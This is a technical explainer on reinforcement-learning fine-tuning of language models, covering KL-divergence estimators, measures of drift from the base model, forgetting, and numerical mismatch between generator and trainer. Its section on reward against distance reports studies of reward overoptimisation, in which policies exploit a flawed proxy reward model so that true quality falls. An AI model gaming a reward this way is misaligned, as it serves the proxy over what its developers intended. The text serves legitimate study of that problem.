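Each sampled token yields one log-ratio, and there are several ways to turn it into an estimate. The three in common use go back to a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. Let s be the base model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's:

k1 = −log s

k2 = ½ × (log s)²

k3 = s − 1 − log s

The earlier example with two possible tokens is enough to compare them. Its true divergence is 0.368 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

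| | Policy | Base | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| Token B | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.659 | 0.337 | 0.674 |

k1 is the definition of KL applied to one sample. Its average is right, but it is negative on token B, which the policy produces less often than the base model would. With only two sampled tokens, the estimate comes out below zero 19% of the time, although a KL divergence can never be negative. k2 avoids negative values but averages 23% too low here.

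k3 adds s − 1 to k1. Under the policy, s averages Σ p × (b/p) = Σ b = 1, so the extra term averages zero and the estimate stays unbiased, provided that the policy can produce everything the base model can. Since log s is never larger than s − 1, k3 is never negative either.

k3 has a reputation for low variance, yet in the table it varies slightly more than k1. The advantage appears when the two models are close. If the policy's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the true divergence is 0.005. k1 then has a standard deviation about 20 times the divergence, while k3's is about a seventh of it. Bringing the standard error down to a tenth of the divergence would take some 40,000 tokens with k1 and about two with k3. k2's bias also shrinks, to 0.3%. Far from the base model, k3 has a weakness of its own, because it grows in proportion to s. A single token that the base model finds 1,000 times as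 likely as the policy does adds 992 to the sum.

These estimates all assume that tokens are sampled from the policy itself. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states that on tokens from any other source, the average no longer estimates either KL divergence. In the example, k3 averages 1.27 over tokens from the base model, while the two actual divergences are 0.37 and 0.51. The personal notes *kl estimators* explain that multiplying each term by the policy's probability divided by the sampling probability corrects the average. Policy lag and training-inference mismatch cause rollouts to come from a distribution slightly different from the policy's, which can slightly bias logged KL curves. An estimator that measures KL accurately can also give the wrong gradient when used as a penalty.

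*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces a random quantity with its average wherever that average can be computed. At each position in a sampled response, both networks already output a probability for every token, so software can calculate the exact divergence over the vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. In the two-token example, this gives 0.368 on every draw. Only the choice of contexts remains random. This method takes more memory because the software must handle 32,000 probabilities per position from each model instead of one.

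### Tokens, responses, prompts and direction

Reported KL values for the same two models can differ by a factor of a hundred, depending on whether they are measured per response or per token. The divergence over a whole response is the sum of its token-level divergences, so 0.01 nats per token becomes 5 nats over a 500-token response. Per-token values also depend on how they are averaged. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a total divergence of 5 nats, and another has 1,000 tokens and a total of 10 nats. Dividing each total by its response's length and then averaging the results, as GRPO's penalty commonly does, gives 0.255 nats per token. Dividing the combined divergence by the combined number of tokens gives 0.015. If a policy learns to write longer responses, its divergence per response can rise while its divergence per token falls.

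The divergence is also an average over prompts, and the logged value normally covers only the prompts in the training batch. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that this is the wrong place to look for damage to older skills. They prove a bound for a model that has learned one task and then trains on another. Let D be the average per-token KL(old ‖ new), measured on the old task's prompts and on text from the old policy. Let H be the maximum response length and B the range of the reward. Then

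change in average reward on the old task ≤ B × √( H × D / 2 )

For 500-token responses with a reward of 0 or 1, a D of 0.0001 limits the loss to 16 percentage points, while a D of 0.004 allows a total loss. The bound is loose because much of the divergence may come from harmless changes in wording. The bound does not use the new task's prompts, so divergence on those prompts can stand in for D only if the two tasks are similar.

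The direction of the KL divergence matters most when one model produces content that the other rarely or never does. Suppose the base model gives a certain kind of answer 5% of the time, and training reduces that to one in a million. KL(policy ‖ base), which samples from the policy, is only 0.05, because the missing answers almost never turn up in the sample. KL(base ‖ policy) is 0.49, and it would be infinite if the answers disappeared completely. If training instead raises an answer from one in a million to 5%, the two values swap. Sampling from the policy is therefore more sensitive to odd new answers, while sampling from the base model is more sensitive to lost variety.

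Training logs usually report KL(policy ‖ base), often called the reverse KL, because it can be estimated from the rollouts already generated for training. Estimating the forward KL, KL(base ‖ policy), requires text sampled from the base model, but one batch can be reused throughout the run.

### Cheaper measures

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average negative log-probability per token, so a high value means the model finds the text surprising. Scoring the policy's outputs with the base model requires no access to the policy beyond its text. This makes the measure usable on a model behind a commercial interface that hides its probabilities. RLHF Book's *Q&A 2* gives the identity that links it to KL:

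KL(p ‖ b) = cross-entropy(p, b) − entropy(p)

The cross-entropy is the logarithm of the base model's perplexity on the policy's text. In the two-token example it is 0.693, the policy's entropy is 0.325, and the difference is 0.368. But the base model in that example gives both tokens equal probability, so its perplexity is 2 even if the policy writes only token A. Perplexity can also fall as the policy's output becomes less varied. If the base model's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the policy always picks the more likely token, perplexity falls from 1.38 on the base model's own text to 1.11 on the policy's. A policy that keeps repeating one stock phrase could therefore get a lower perplexity, and so a better score, than the base model.

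Computing entropy requires only the policy's own probabilities. Entropy detects when the distribution narrows, but not when it shifts without changing its spread. For example, if a policy's probabilities for two outputs change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), its entropy stays the same, even though its KL divergence from the starting policy is 1.76 nats.

Repetition and variety can be measured from text alone. One common measure is the share of adjacent word pairs that are distinct. "The cat sat the cat sat the cat sat" has eight pairs, of which three are distinct, so it scores 0.375. Applied across many responses to one prompt, the same measure can detect responses that are individually fluent but nearly identical. The share falls as texts get longer, even in healthy prose, so comparisons need texts of equal length. It also doesn't measure whether a text is true.

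The distance between two sets of weights requires no text at all, only both models' parameters. For small changes, Luo and colleagues write the divergence as

KL ≈ ½ × Δᵀ F Δ

where Δ is the change in the parameters and F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the output probabilities respond to each of them. A change of 0.1 in a parameter with a Fisher value of 100 contributes 0.5 nats. The same change in a parameter with a value of 0.01 contributes 0.00005. Plain weight distance treats the two as equal.

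| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL(policy ‖ base) | text from the policy, probabilities from both models | answers the policy has stopped giving |
| KL(base ‖ policy) | text from the base model, probabilities from both models | new text the base model would hardly ever write |
| Base model's perplexity | the policy's text, the base model's probabilities | narrowing onto text the base model finds likely |
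| Entropy | the policy's probabilities | a shift that leaves the spread unchanged |
| Repetition and variety counts | text only | fluent errors |
| Weight distance | both sets of weights | how much the outputs changed |

### Reward against distance

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of what distance predicts. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained policies from the GPT-3 series against a proxy, using PPO with no KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

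The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of KL(policy ‖ base), the gold score's change from its starting value followed

R = d × ( α − β × log d )

where α and β are constants fitted to each setting. For best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights alone and simply keeps the response with the highest proxy score out of n, the fit was R = d × (α − β × d).

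The first formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where its derivative is zero. The gain falls to zero at e times that distance, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If α were 1 and β were 0.5, the gold score would peak at a KL of 7.4 and return to its starting level at a KL of 55.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different functional forms. The one for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right near the start of a run. They chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000 (a divergence of about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the results for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached the peak at almost the same KL.

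Gao and colleagues varied the strength of a KL penalty in one set of runs. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base model, not on the strength of the penalty. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping the run early. It raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. The researchers caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

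The curve seems to have the same shape in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that learn directly from preference data, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

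Neither paper explains how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer for rewards that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The gain cannot exceed σ × √(2 × KL), the same expression that the KL-penalised optimum gave for bell-curve rewards. A second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about the others, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with their number. Together,

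gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the allowed KL per response and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt. A sensible K therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. Over that range, √(log M) rises by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the √(log M) result for that proxy, but √(log M) fitted the larger proxies better.

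Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training policies. With at most 8,192 candidates per prompt, best-of-n reached a divergence of about 8 nats. Their theory also assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward, so the theory yields a ceiling on true reward rather than a peak followed by a decline. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured occurs only if the proxy is systematically wrong, like the one that overrated garbled text in the three-text example.

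### Forgetting against distance

A model can also lose abilities that the new training never exercises, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The run may still look entirely successful on its own task, which distinguishes forgetting from collapse.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They trained some copies to imitate example answers and others with GRPO without a KL penalty, then used six unrelated benchmarks to measure how much each copy had forgotten. At equal accuracy on the new task, the copies trained to imitate answers had forgotten far more than the GRPO copies. A quadratic function of the forward KL(base ‖ policy), measured only on the new task's prompts, explained 71% of the variance in forgetting.

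In a smaller experiment, a three-layer network learned to classify pictures of digits and clothing. It was then trained further on the digits alone, with any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on the clothing. Across about 500 runs per method, the forward KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, the reverse KL 93%, and total variation 80%. Distances between weights explained 34% to 58%, and distances between internal activations 52% to 55%. Because the two directions of KL gave similar results, the experiment supports comparing outputs much more strongly than it supports using one particular direction.

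Equally accurate models can end up at different distances from the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all policies that are always right, the one with the smallest KL(policy ‖ base) keeps the base model's correct answers in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. Its distance is −log of the probability that the base model was right. Suppose any even label is correct for some picture, and the base model gives the even labels a total probability of 80%, including 5% for "0". Rescaling the even labels' probabilities to sum to 100% gives a distance of 0.22 nats. Always answering "0" is just as accurate but gives a distance of 3.0 nats.

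Imitation training moves the policy towards whatever answers the examples contain, while reinforcement learning changes how likely the policy is to give answers it already produces. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the perfect policy nearest to the starting one, but their proof relies on a convexity assumption that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for safety training in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained five models to behave safely, four from the Qwen2.5 family with 3 to 32 billion parameters and one from Mistral. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at a range of learning rates and for one or two passes through the data. Scores from the safety and helpfulness reward models both fell as the per-token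 KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, and the larger models lost less. At about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness dropped sharply in all five models.

At that distance, the fine-tuned model gives each token it generates about 1.35 times the probability that the earlier model would, on average (geometric mean). Over a 200-token answer, the divergence adds up to 60 nats, six times that of best-of-n with 60,000 candidates. The value of 0.3 was read from a plot for one fine-tuning dataset, so it is a poor choice for a general limit. The plot compares models after fine-tuning, so it also doesn't show whether a rising KL would have given warning in time.

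#### Replications and objections

Later studies mostly agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation, but they disagree about the role of KL. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) confirmed the difference in forgetting on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, and concluded that the KL penalty was not the main reason for it.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained models on new documents instead of tasks with a reward. The models lost most in the skills that earlier post-training had improved most, such as following instructions and solving mathematics problems, with a correlation of about 0.9. Skills that dated from pretraining hardly declined. No single distance could reveal this difference between skills.

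Luo and colleagues dispute the evidence that models forget little when trained with reinforcement learning. They suspect that earlier studies used tasks that were too narrow, or too old and possibly already in the pretraining data. They assembled five recent datasets of questions about images, including medical pictures, navigation and financial charts, and trained vision-language models on them one after another. With standard reinforcement learning, the models forgot earlier tasks. GRPO's KL penalty, computed on the current task's prompts, did not prevent this and slowed learning.

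Shenfeld and colleagues trained each model on one new task and tested it on general benchmarks, so this result doesn't flatly contradict theirs. But it suggests that divergence on the new task is least reliable in long sequences of dissimilar tasks, where someone would most want a warning. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) still explicitly assumes the relation, which it calls the KL-forgetting law, and derives further results from it.

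### Why the correlation does not make KL the cause

Training for longer, or at a higher learning rate, moves the policy further from the base model and also gives every other side effect more time to develop. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root was roughly proportional to the number of steps. Any harm that built up steadily during training would have formed a smooth curve when plotted against it. Sabbaghi and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of passes, which also makes it hard to separate the effect of distance from other effects of training.

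Models equally far from the base model can be damaged to different degrees, so distance itself does not cause the damage. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n did for the same amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods. They point out that a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward, adding divergence without harm, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Under the formula for the nearest perfect policy, a policy that learns to be right every time on a task where the base model succeeded 1% of the time moves at least 4.6 nats. A policy that answers every prompt with one nonsensical reply, to which the base model gave a probability of 1%, also moves 4.6 nats.

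The best evidence that divergence plays a causal role in forgetting comes from interventions. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy at the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model, then trained a network on them. It forgot even less than the networks trained with reinforcement learning. They also trained another model on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and it matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that the distribution a model ends up with matters more than the algorithm that produced it. Neither result isolates the effect of KL divergence, because labels close to the base model's own outputs also require smaller changes to everything else in the network.

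The fit for the language models also leaves 29% of the variance unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, noting that the errors average zero. But the errors of any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, whether the unexplained variance comes from noise or from a cause the fit omits.

The source of the training data may be a missing cause of forgetting. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with and without its KL penalty and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting in every case except Llama models trained to follow instructions. Training on text from the current policy did make a difference. Even models trained by imitation forgot much less when their examples came from the policy at the start of each pass through the data.

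They illustrate the mechanism with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve, imitation preserved the old knowledge slightly better than reinforcement learning did. When the model had a separate curve for each, imitation moved probability away from the old curve, while reinforcement learning left it almost intact. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the two curves are far enough apart, a reverse-KL objective puts exponentially little pressure on the old one. On this account, learning from the policy's own text keeps both divergence and forgetting low, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other.

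Experiments that directly penalize KL divergence have had mixed results. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning and found that the model lost about as much ability in instruction following, mathematics and programming as it did without the penalty. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports almost no forgetting when a KL penalty is combined with replay, which mixes data resembling the earlier training data into the new data.

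Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the text the penalty is applied to. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replay works better when it keeps the KL divergence low on the replayed text than when the model trains on that text again. Text generated by the model itself worked as well as the original pretraining data. This fits the bound of Luo and colleagues, in which the divergence on the old material limits forgetting. The same change in a model could then look harmless or alarming depending on the prompts used to measure it.

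## Controlled experiments on exploding gradients in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning runs break down while the generating program and the training program assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Rounding differences between the two programs may bias the updates until the run fails. Alternatively, the updates may already be going wrong and move the model to weights at which rounding matters more. The gradient norm and the probability mismatch would rise together in both cases, so the logs of a failing run can't distinguish them. To do that, researchers have to change one part of the process, such as the rounding or the learning rate, and keep the rest the same.

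### Making the two programs agree exactly

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language-model training, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and the total is 258.

The generating program and the training program add numbers in different orders, partly because they use different code for the same operations. Graphics processors also split long sums into blocks, and the split can depend on the batch size, which is the number of responses processed at once. Even a single program can therefore give a token a slightly different probability when the batch size changes.

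*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* removes both causes. Its generating program, VeXact, runs the same model code as the training program and uses batch-invariant operations, which split and add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The log-probability VeXact computes for a token therefore equals the training program's value to the last bit.

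The first experiments trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. One run generated its responses with vLLM, a widely used program, and the other with VeXact. Both runs used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient without PPO's ratio or clip, and took one update per batch, so policy lag and clipping could not have caused a difference between them.

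| | Training reward | Score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run began to degrade after step 280, with visible disturbances in the loss and gradient norm, while the VeXact run kept improving. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model without separate experts, showed the same contrast. Only the generating program differed between the runs, so the mismatch was a cause of these breakdowns and not just a by-product. The study reports repeats of the GRPO comparison with other random seeds, but none of the REINFORCE runs.

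Exact agreement does not always change the result. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, describes a run on Qwen3-4B-Base in which exactly matching the programs left the reward curve unchanged but slowed generation. *Detent* (2026) achieved bit-identical probabilities over 100 steps on Llama-3.1-8B, with each step taking at most 4% longer than in the ordinary setup. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) proposes another approach, aligning the points where the two programs round their numbers.

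### Falling reward under a flat KL

The denominator of GRPO's importance ratio is an "old" probability, which can be obtained in two ways. In recomputation, the training program scores the sampled tokens again with the old weights. In bypass, the training program uses the probabilities that the generating program recorded during sampling. If the two programs match exactly, both methods give the same ratio.

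*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compared VeXact, recomputation and bypass runs on Qwen3-1.7B, with four updates per batch of rollouts. Training reward stayed at about 0.93 in the VeXact run. In the recomputation run, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and fell again after step 1,610 to almost zero. In the bypass run, it dropped to roughly 0.4 and stayed above zero, and the loss showed no comparable spike. Monitoring only for large gradients would have missed most of the decline in both the recomputation and bypass runs.

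The KL divergence gave no warning in the recomputation run either. Its k1 and k3 estimates stayed close to those of the healthy VeXact run for about 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. However, these estimates compare the current policy with the one that generated the current batch, at most three updates earlier, so they measure policy lag, not distance from the base model.

The curve is flat under recomputation because the training program computes both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so the numerical gap between the programs cancels out. Under bypass, the gap remains in the ratio, and the KL estimates rose noticeably.

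The updates were already skewed while the KL was flat. For each token, the study calculated how much the importance ratio r shifts the loss, which is −(r − 1) × A for advantage A, once using the generating program's old probability and once using the training program's. In the VeXact run the two results agreed. In the vLLM run, the shift based on the generating program's probabilities stayed near zero, while the shift based on the training program's probabilities differed with the sign of the advantage. It was larger and positive for tokens with negative advantages, which means their ratios were above 1, where PPO's clip sets no limit for such tokens.

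Bypass uses the correct denominator, so a wrong denominator can't explain its failure. The training program computes the gradient from its own probabilities, but the generating program produces the text. An update can make a token more probable in the training program and less probable in the generating program. The study checked the first 10 steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 17.3% of tokens, the log-probability moved opposite to the sign of the token's advantage. With VeXact, this happened for no tokens.

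The zero is surprising because all tokens share the same parameters, so even an exact gradient step would normally push some of them in the wrong direction. The study describes the experiment as minimal and gives few details. The difference between the two setups supports the explanation, but the 17.3% comes from early training on one small model, long before any collapse. It doesn't show how many misdirected tokens a run can have without collapsing.

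#### Corrections that came close

VeXact also provides a standard for judging corrections that leave the mismatch in place. The best corrections in the study weighted each token by the ratio of the training program's old probability to the generating program's, capped at 2, and discarded whole responses whose accumulated mismatch passed a threshold. Their reward curves closely followed VeXact's. Discarding responses without weighting tokens worked less well, and it worked even worse when the threshold applied to how far the policy had moved since generation, because that quantity mixes ordinary learning with numerical error. According to the study, discarded responses may contain useful information, and there is no principled way to choose the thresholds without a matched run.

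The cap on the weights affects gradient size. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compared corrections on a small mixture-of-experts model, with three seeds each. Methods that bounded each token's ratio kept the peak gradient norm below 4. The exact, unbounded ratio removes more of the bias in theory, but its gradient norm peaked at 70 and its reward was lower. A filter on whole responses had the smallest gradients, mainly because it discarded 95% of the responses.

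### The case that optimisation drives the mismatch

*Beyond Precision* examines the same kind of breakdown but gives a different diagnosis. Its main runs trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with 64 problems per batch, 16 responses per problem, and one update per batch. Validation accuracy collapsed around step 300, as the mismatch began to climb. An earlier version of the paper put both events at steps 350 to 400. The gradient norm also grew, although the training setup rescaled any gradient with a norm above 1 before the update.

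The decisive experiment cut the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. The mismatch stayed low and the collapse did not occur. If the mismatch were rounding noise of a fixed size, the learning rate should not have affected it. *Beyond Precision* concludes that the size of the mismatch depends on the model's current weights. It suggests that late updates move the model into sharply curved regions that amplify rounding errors, but it does not test the curvature and calls this an open question.

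A run with a tenth of the learning rate might just be collapsing ten times more slowly. *Beyond Precision* argues that it wasn't, because the slower run's progress included a sudden surge around step 1,500 and so didn't simply follow the faster run's course at a slower pace. This is suggestive at best. The paper's earlier version has better evidence from a run with a decaying learning rate, where the mismatch stayed low for nearly 3,000 steps. If the rate halved every 204 steps down to a floor of 10% of its starting value, as in the later experiments, 3,000 steps would equal about 600 at the full rate. That is roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as many as the constant-rate run in that version completed before collapsing.

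Other runs also link the mismatch to the updates. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that the gap between the two programs' probabilities grew substantially when Qwen3-1.7B-Base took 16 updates per batch of rollouts. A setup with one update per batch stayed stable, though it also used larger batches for each update. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, the gap grew without limit and the reward crashed when the developers removed the KL penalty.

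#### Response length and the squared bound

The average response in the *Beyond Precision* runs grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, around step 110 for the 4-billion-parameter model and step 90 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The paper treats this jump as an early warning and gives a bound to explain why longer responses are riskier. Let T be the response length, Δ the largest total variation distance between the two programs' next-token probabilities in any context, and B the largest possible length of ∇ log p for one token. With rewards of 0 or 1,

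error in the average gradient ≤ 2 × B × Δ × T²

The square comes from adding up two effects. At each position, the two programs choose the next token slightly differently, which contributes at most 2Δ. They also reach that position through slightly different texts, and this difference grows by up to 2Δ per token, so after t tokens it is at most 2tΔ. Adding both effects over all T positions gives Δ × (T² + T), which is at most 2ΔT², so tripling the length multiplies the bound by nine.

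The bound is weak for real runs. Each gradient has a norm of at most B × T, so their difference is already limited to 2 × B × T. The squared bound improves on this only while Δ × T is below 1. If Δ were 0.001, the squared bound would stop being informative at 1,000 tokens, and Δ is probably much larger because it is the worst case over all contexts. The derivation also treats Δ as fixed, so it explains how sequence length could amplify a constant numerical gap but doesn't prove the central claim of *Beyond Precision*, that the gap itself grows.

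#### Halving the learning rate

The remedy is a schedule that halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a floor, by default a tenth of the starting value. The interval is about 1.8 times the step at which response length jumps. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this gives 198 steps, close to the 204 the researchers used. Their learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for the first 204 steps, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the next 204, and so on down to 10⁻⁷.

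| Model | Length jump | Halving interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | step 110 | 125 | stable |
| | | 204 | stable, slightly better |
| | | 250 | collapse, but later |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | step 90 | 100 | no significant harm from decaying early |
| | | 160 | best result |
| | | 204 | accuracy declined |

An interval of 204 steps worked for the smaller model but was too long for the larger one, so a fixed interval would not have suited both. In both models, the interval that failed was about 2.3 times the step at which the length jumped. However, the researchers chose the factor of 1.8 from these same runs, and two models are too few to establish a rule.

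They also tested whether the timing of collapse depended instead on the number of passes through the data. With a quarter of the problems, collapse came slightly later than with the full set, even though each problem came up four times as often. With only 2.5% of the problems, the run still improved for 300 steps. Repetition therefore does not seem to determine when collapse happens.

The schedule is useful because it stabilised runs with and without importance weighting, but this result doesn't establish what the lower learning rate fixed. Smaller updates reduce the harm from noisy gradients even when the two programs agree exactly, and they also keep the policy more varied. The experiment shows that update size affects the mismatch, but not that the mismatch is harmless or that noisy gradients appeared first.

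### Does FP16 solve the problem?

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the breakdowns to the BF16 number format. BF16 uses 8 bits for the exponent, which sets the range of numbers, and 7 for the fraction, which sets their precision. FP16, an older format of the same size, uses 5 and 10. The next number after 1 is about 1.008 in BF16 and 1.001 in FP16, so rounding errors are about eight times smaller in FP16. But the largest number in FP16 is about 65,500, and very small gradients can round to zero. Training software avoids rounding them to zero by multiplying the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor.

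When Qi and colleagues scored the same responses with both programs, the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. They then built a training set of 1,460 mathematics questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly in 20% to 80% of attempts. A sound method should reach almost 100% accuracy on this set. In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% with one training framework and 84% with another before it collapsed. Adding a capped weight to each token raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. A method that discarded whole mismatched responses stayed stable but learned slowly and reached 95%. The basic importance-weighted policy gradient in FP16 reached 99%.

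Before training, the model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16, so better answers from FP16 generation can't explain the gain. FP16 runs also did better than BF16 runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, on the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and on a model derived from Llama, whose BF16 run became unstable after about 150 steps. Unsloth's *FP16 vs BF16 for RL*, the documentation of a fine-tuning library, also reports much smaller gradient norms in FP16.

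Another test changed the generating program's number format but left training in BF16. Greater precision in generation delayed the collapse, and a 32-bit generator prevented it, although generation then took almost three times as long. BF16 training can therefore be stable, and stability seems to depend on how closely the two programs agree, which fits the VeXact result.

*Beyond Precision* tested FP16 in its own setup and found a collapse similar to the one in BF16. The halving schedule, with the same interval as before, stabilised that run too. This one result refutes the claim that FP16 always solves the problem. It doesn't invalidate the improvements that Qi and colleagues measured, since the two studies used different starting models and data. Qi and colleagues also say that FP16 is not the best choice everywhere, and that very large models might exceed its range.

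#### Hugging Face's precision tests

Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on a task with an obvious solution. The reward was the negative of the response's length, so the best policy ends its response immediately. A working setup solved the task within 100 steps. FP32 in the table is the standard 32-bit format.

| Stored weights | Training arithmetic | Generator | Learning rate | Learned the task? |
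|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | no |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 10⁻⁶ | yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | no |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 10⁻⁶ | yes |

Making the training arithmetic more precise while the generator stayed in BF16 caused a failure, so matching the two programs' precision mattered more than the precision of either one. This time the model didn't learn, even though its gradients didn't explode. Its average reward moved from −101 to −96, while the matched run went from −109 to −20.

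Hugging Face traces this to what it calls phantom clipping. If the policy has not changed but the numerical gap makes a token's log-probability 0.25 higher in the training program than in the generator, the ratio of the two probabilities is e^0.25, or about 1.28. This exceeds PPO's limit of 1.2, so PPO gives the token no gradient if its advantage is positive, just as it would if the policy had really changed that much. At step 3, clipping affected 13.5% of tokens in the mismatched run and 1.0% in the matched run.

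Two interventions support this mechanism. Removing the numerical gap from the ratio restored learning, and so did leaving the gap in place but widening the clipping range until no token reached its limits. Phantom clipping can't explain the VeXact result with REINFORCE, which has no clip, but it could contribute to the decline of the bypass run, whose ratio mixes the two programs' probabilities in the same way.

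The setup in the row with BF16 weights fails for a separate reason, because it trains and generates in the same format. In BF16, an update of 10⁻⁶ to a weight of 1.0 rounds away, and only weights below about 0.0003 would change. Keeping the stored weights in FP32 lets small updates accumulate. This also shows why a higher learning rate rescued two of the failed setups here, where the updates were too small to have an effect, while a lower one rescued the runs in *Beyond Precision*, where they were too damaging.

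### Which explanations fit together

The VeXact experiments and *Beyond Precision* are compatible if the failure is a feedback loop. In such a loop, rounding creates a small mismatch between generator and trainer, the mismatch biases the update, and the update moves the model to weights at which the mismatch is larger. Exact agreement removes the initial mismatch, importance weights reduce the bias, and a lower learning rate makes each update smaller. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), runs with one update per batch collapsed quickly without importance weights. Reusing the generator's choice of experts during training also reduced the mismatch there, but did not improve performance.

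Hugging Face's measurements suggest one way that learning can enlarge the mismatch. Rare tokens had much larger numerical gaps than common ones. As the policy became confident about ending its responses, almost every other token became rare, and the average gap rose to 9 in log-probability. Those runs still learned the task because the gap did not enter their importance ratios. Whether a large mismatch is harmful therefore depends on how the training objective uses the probabilities.

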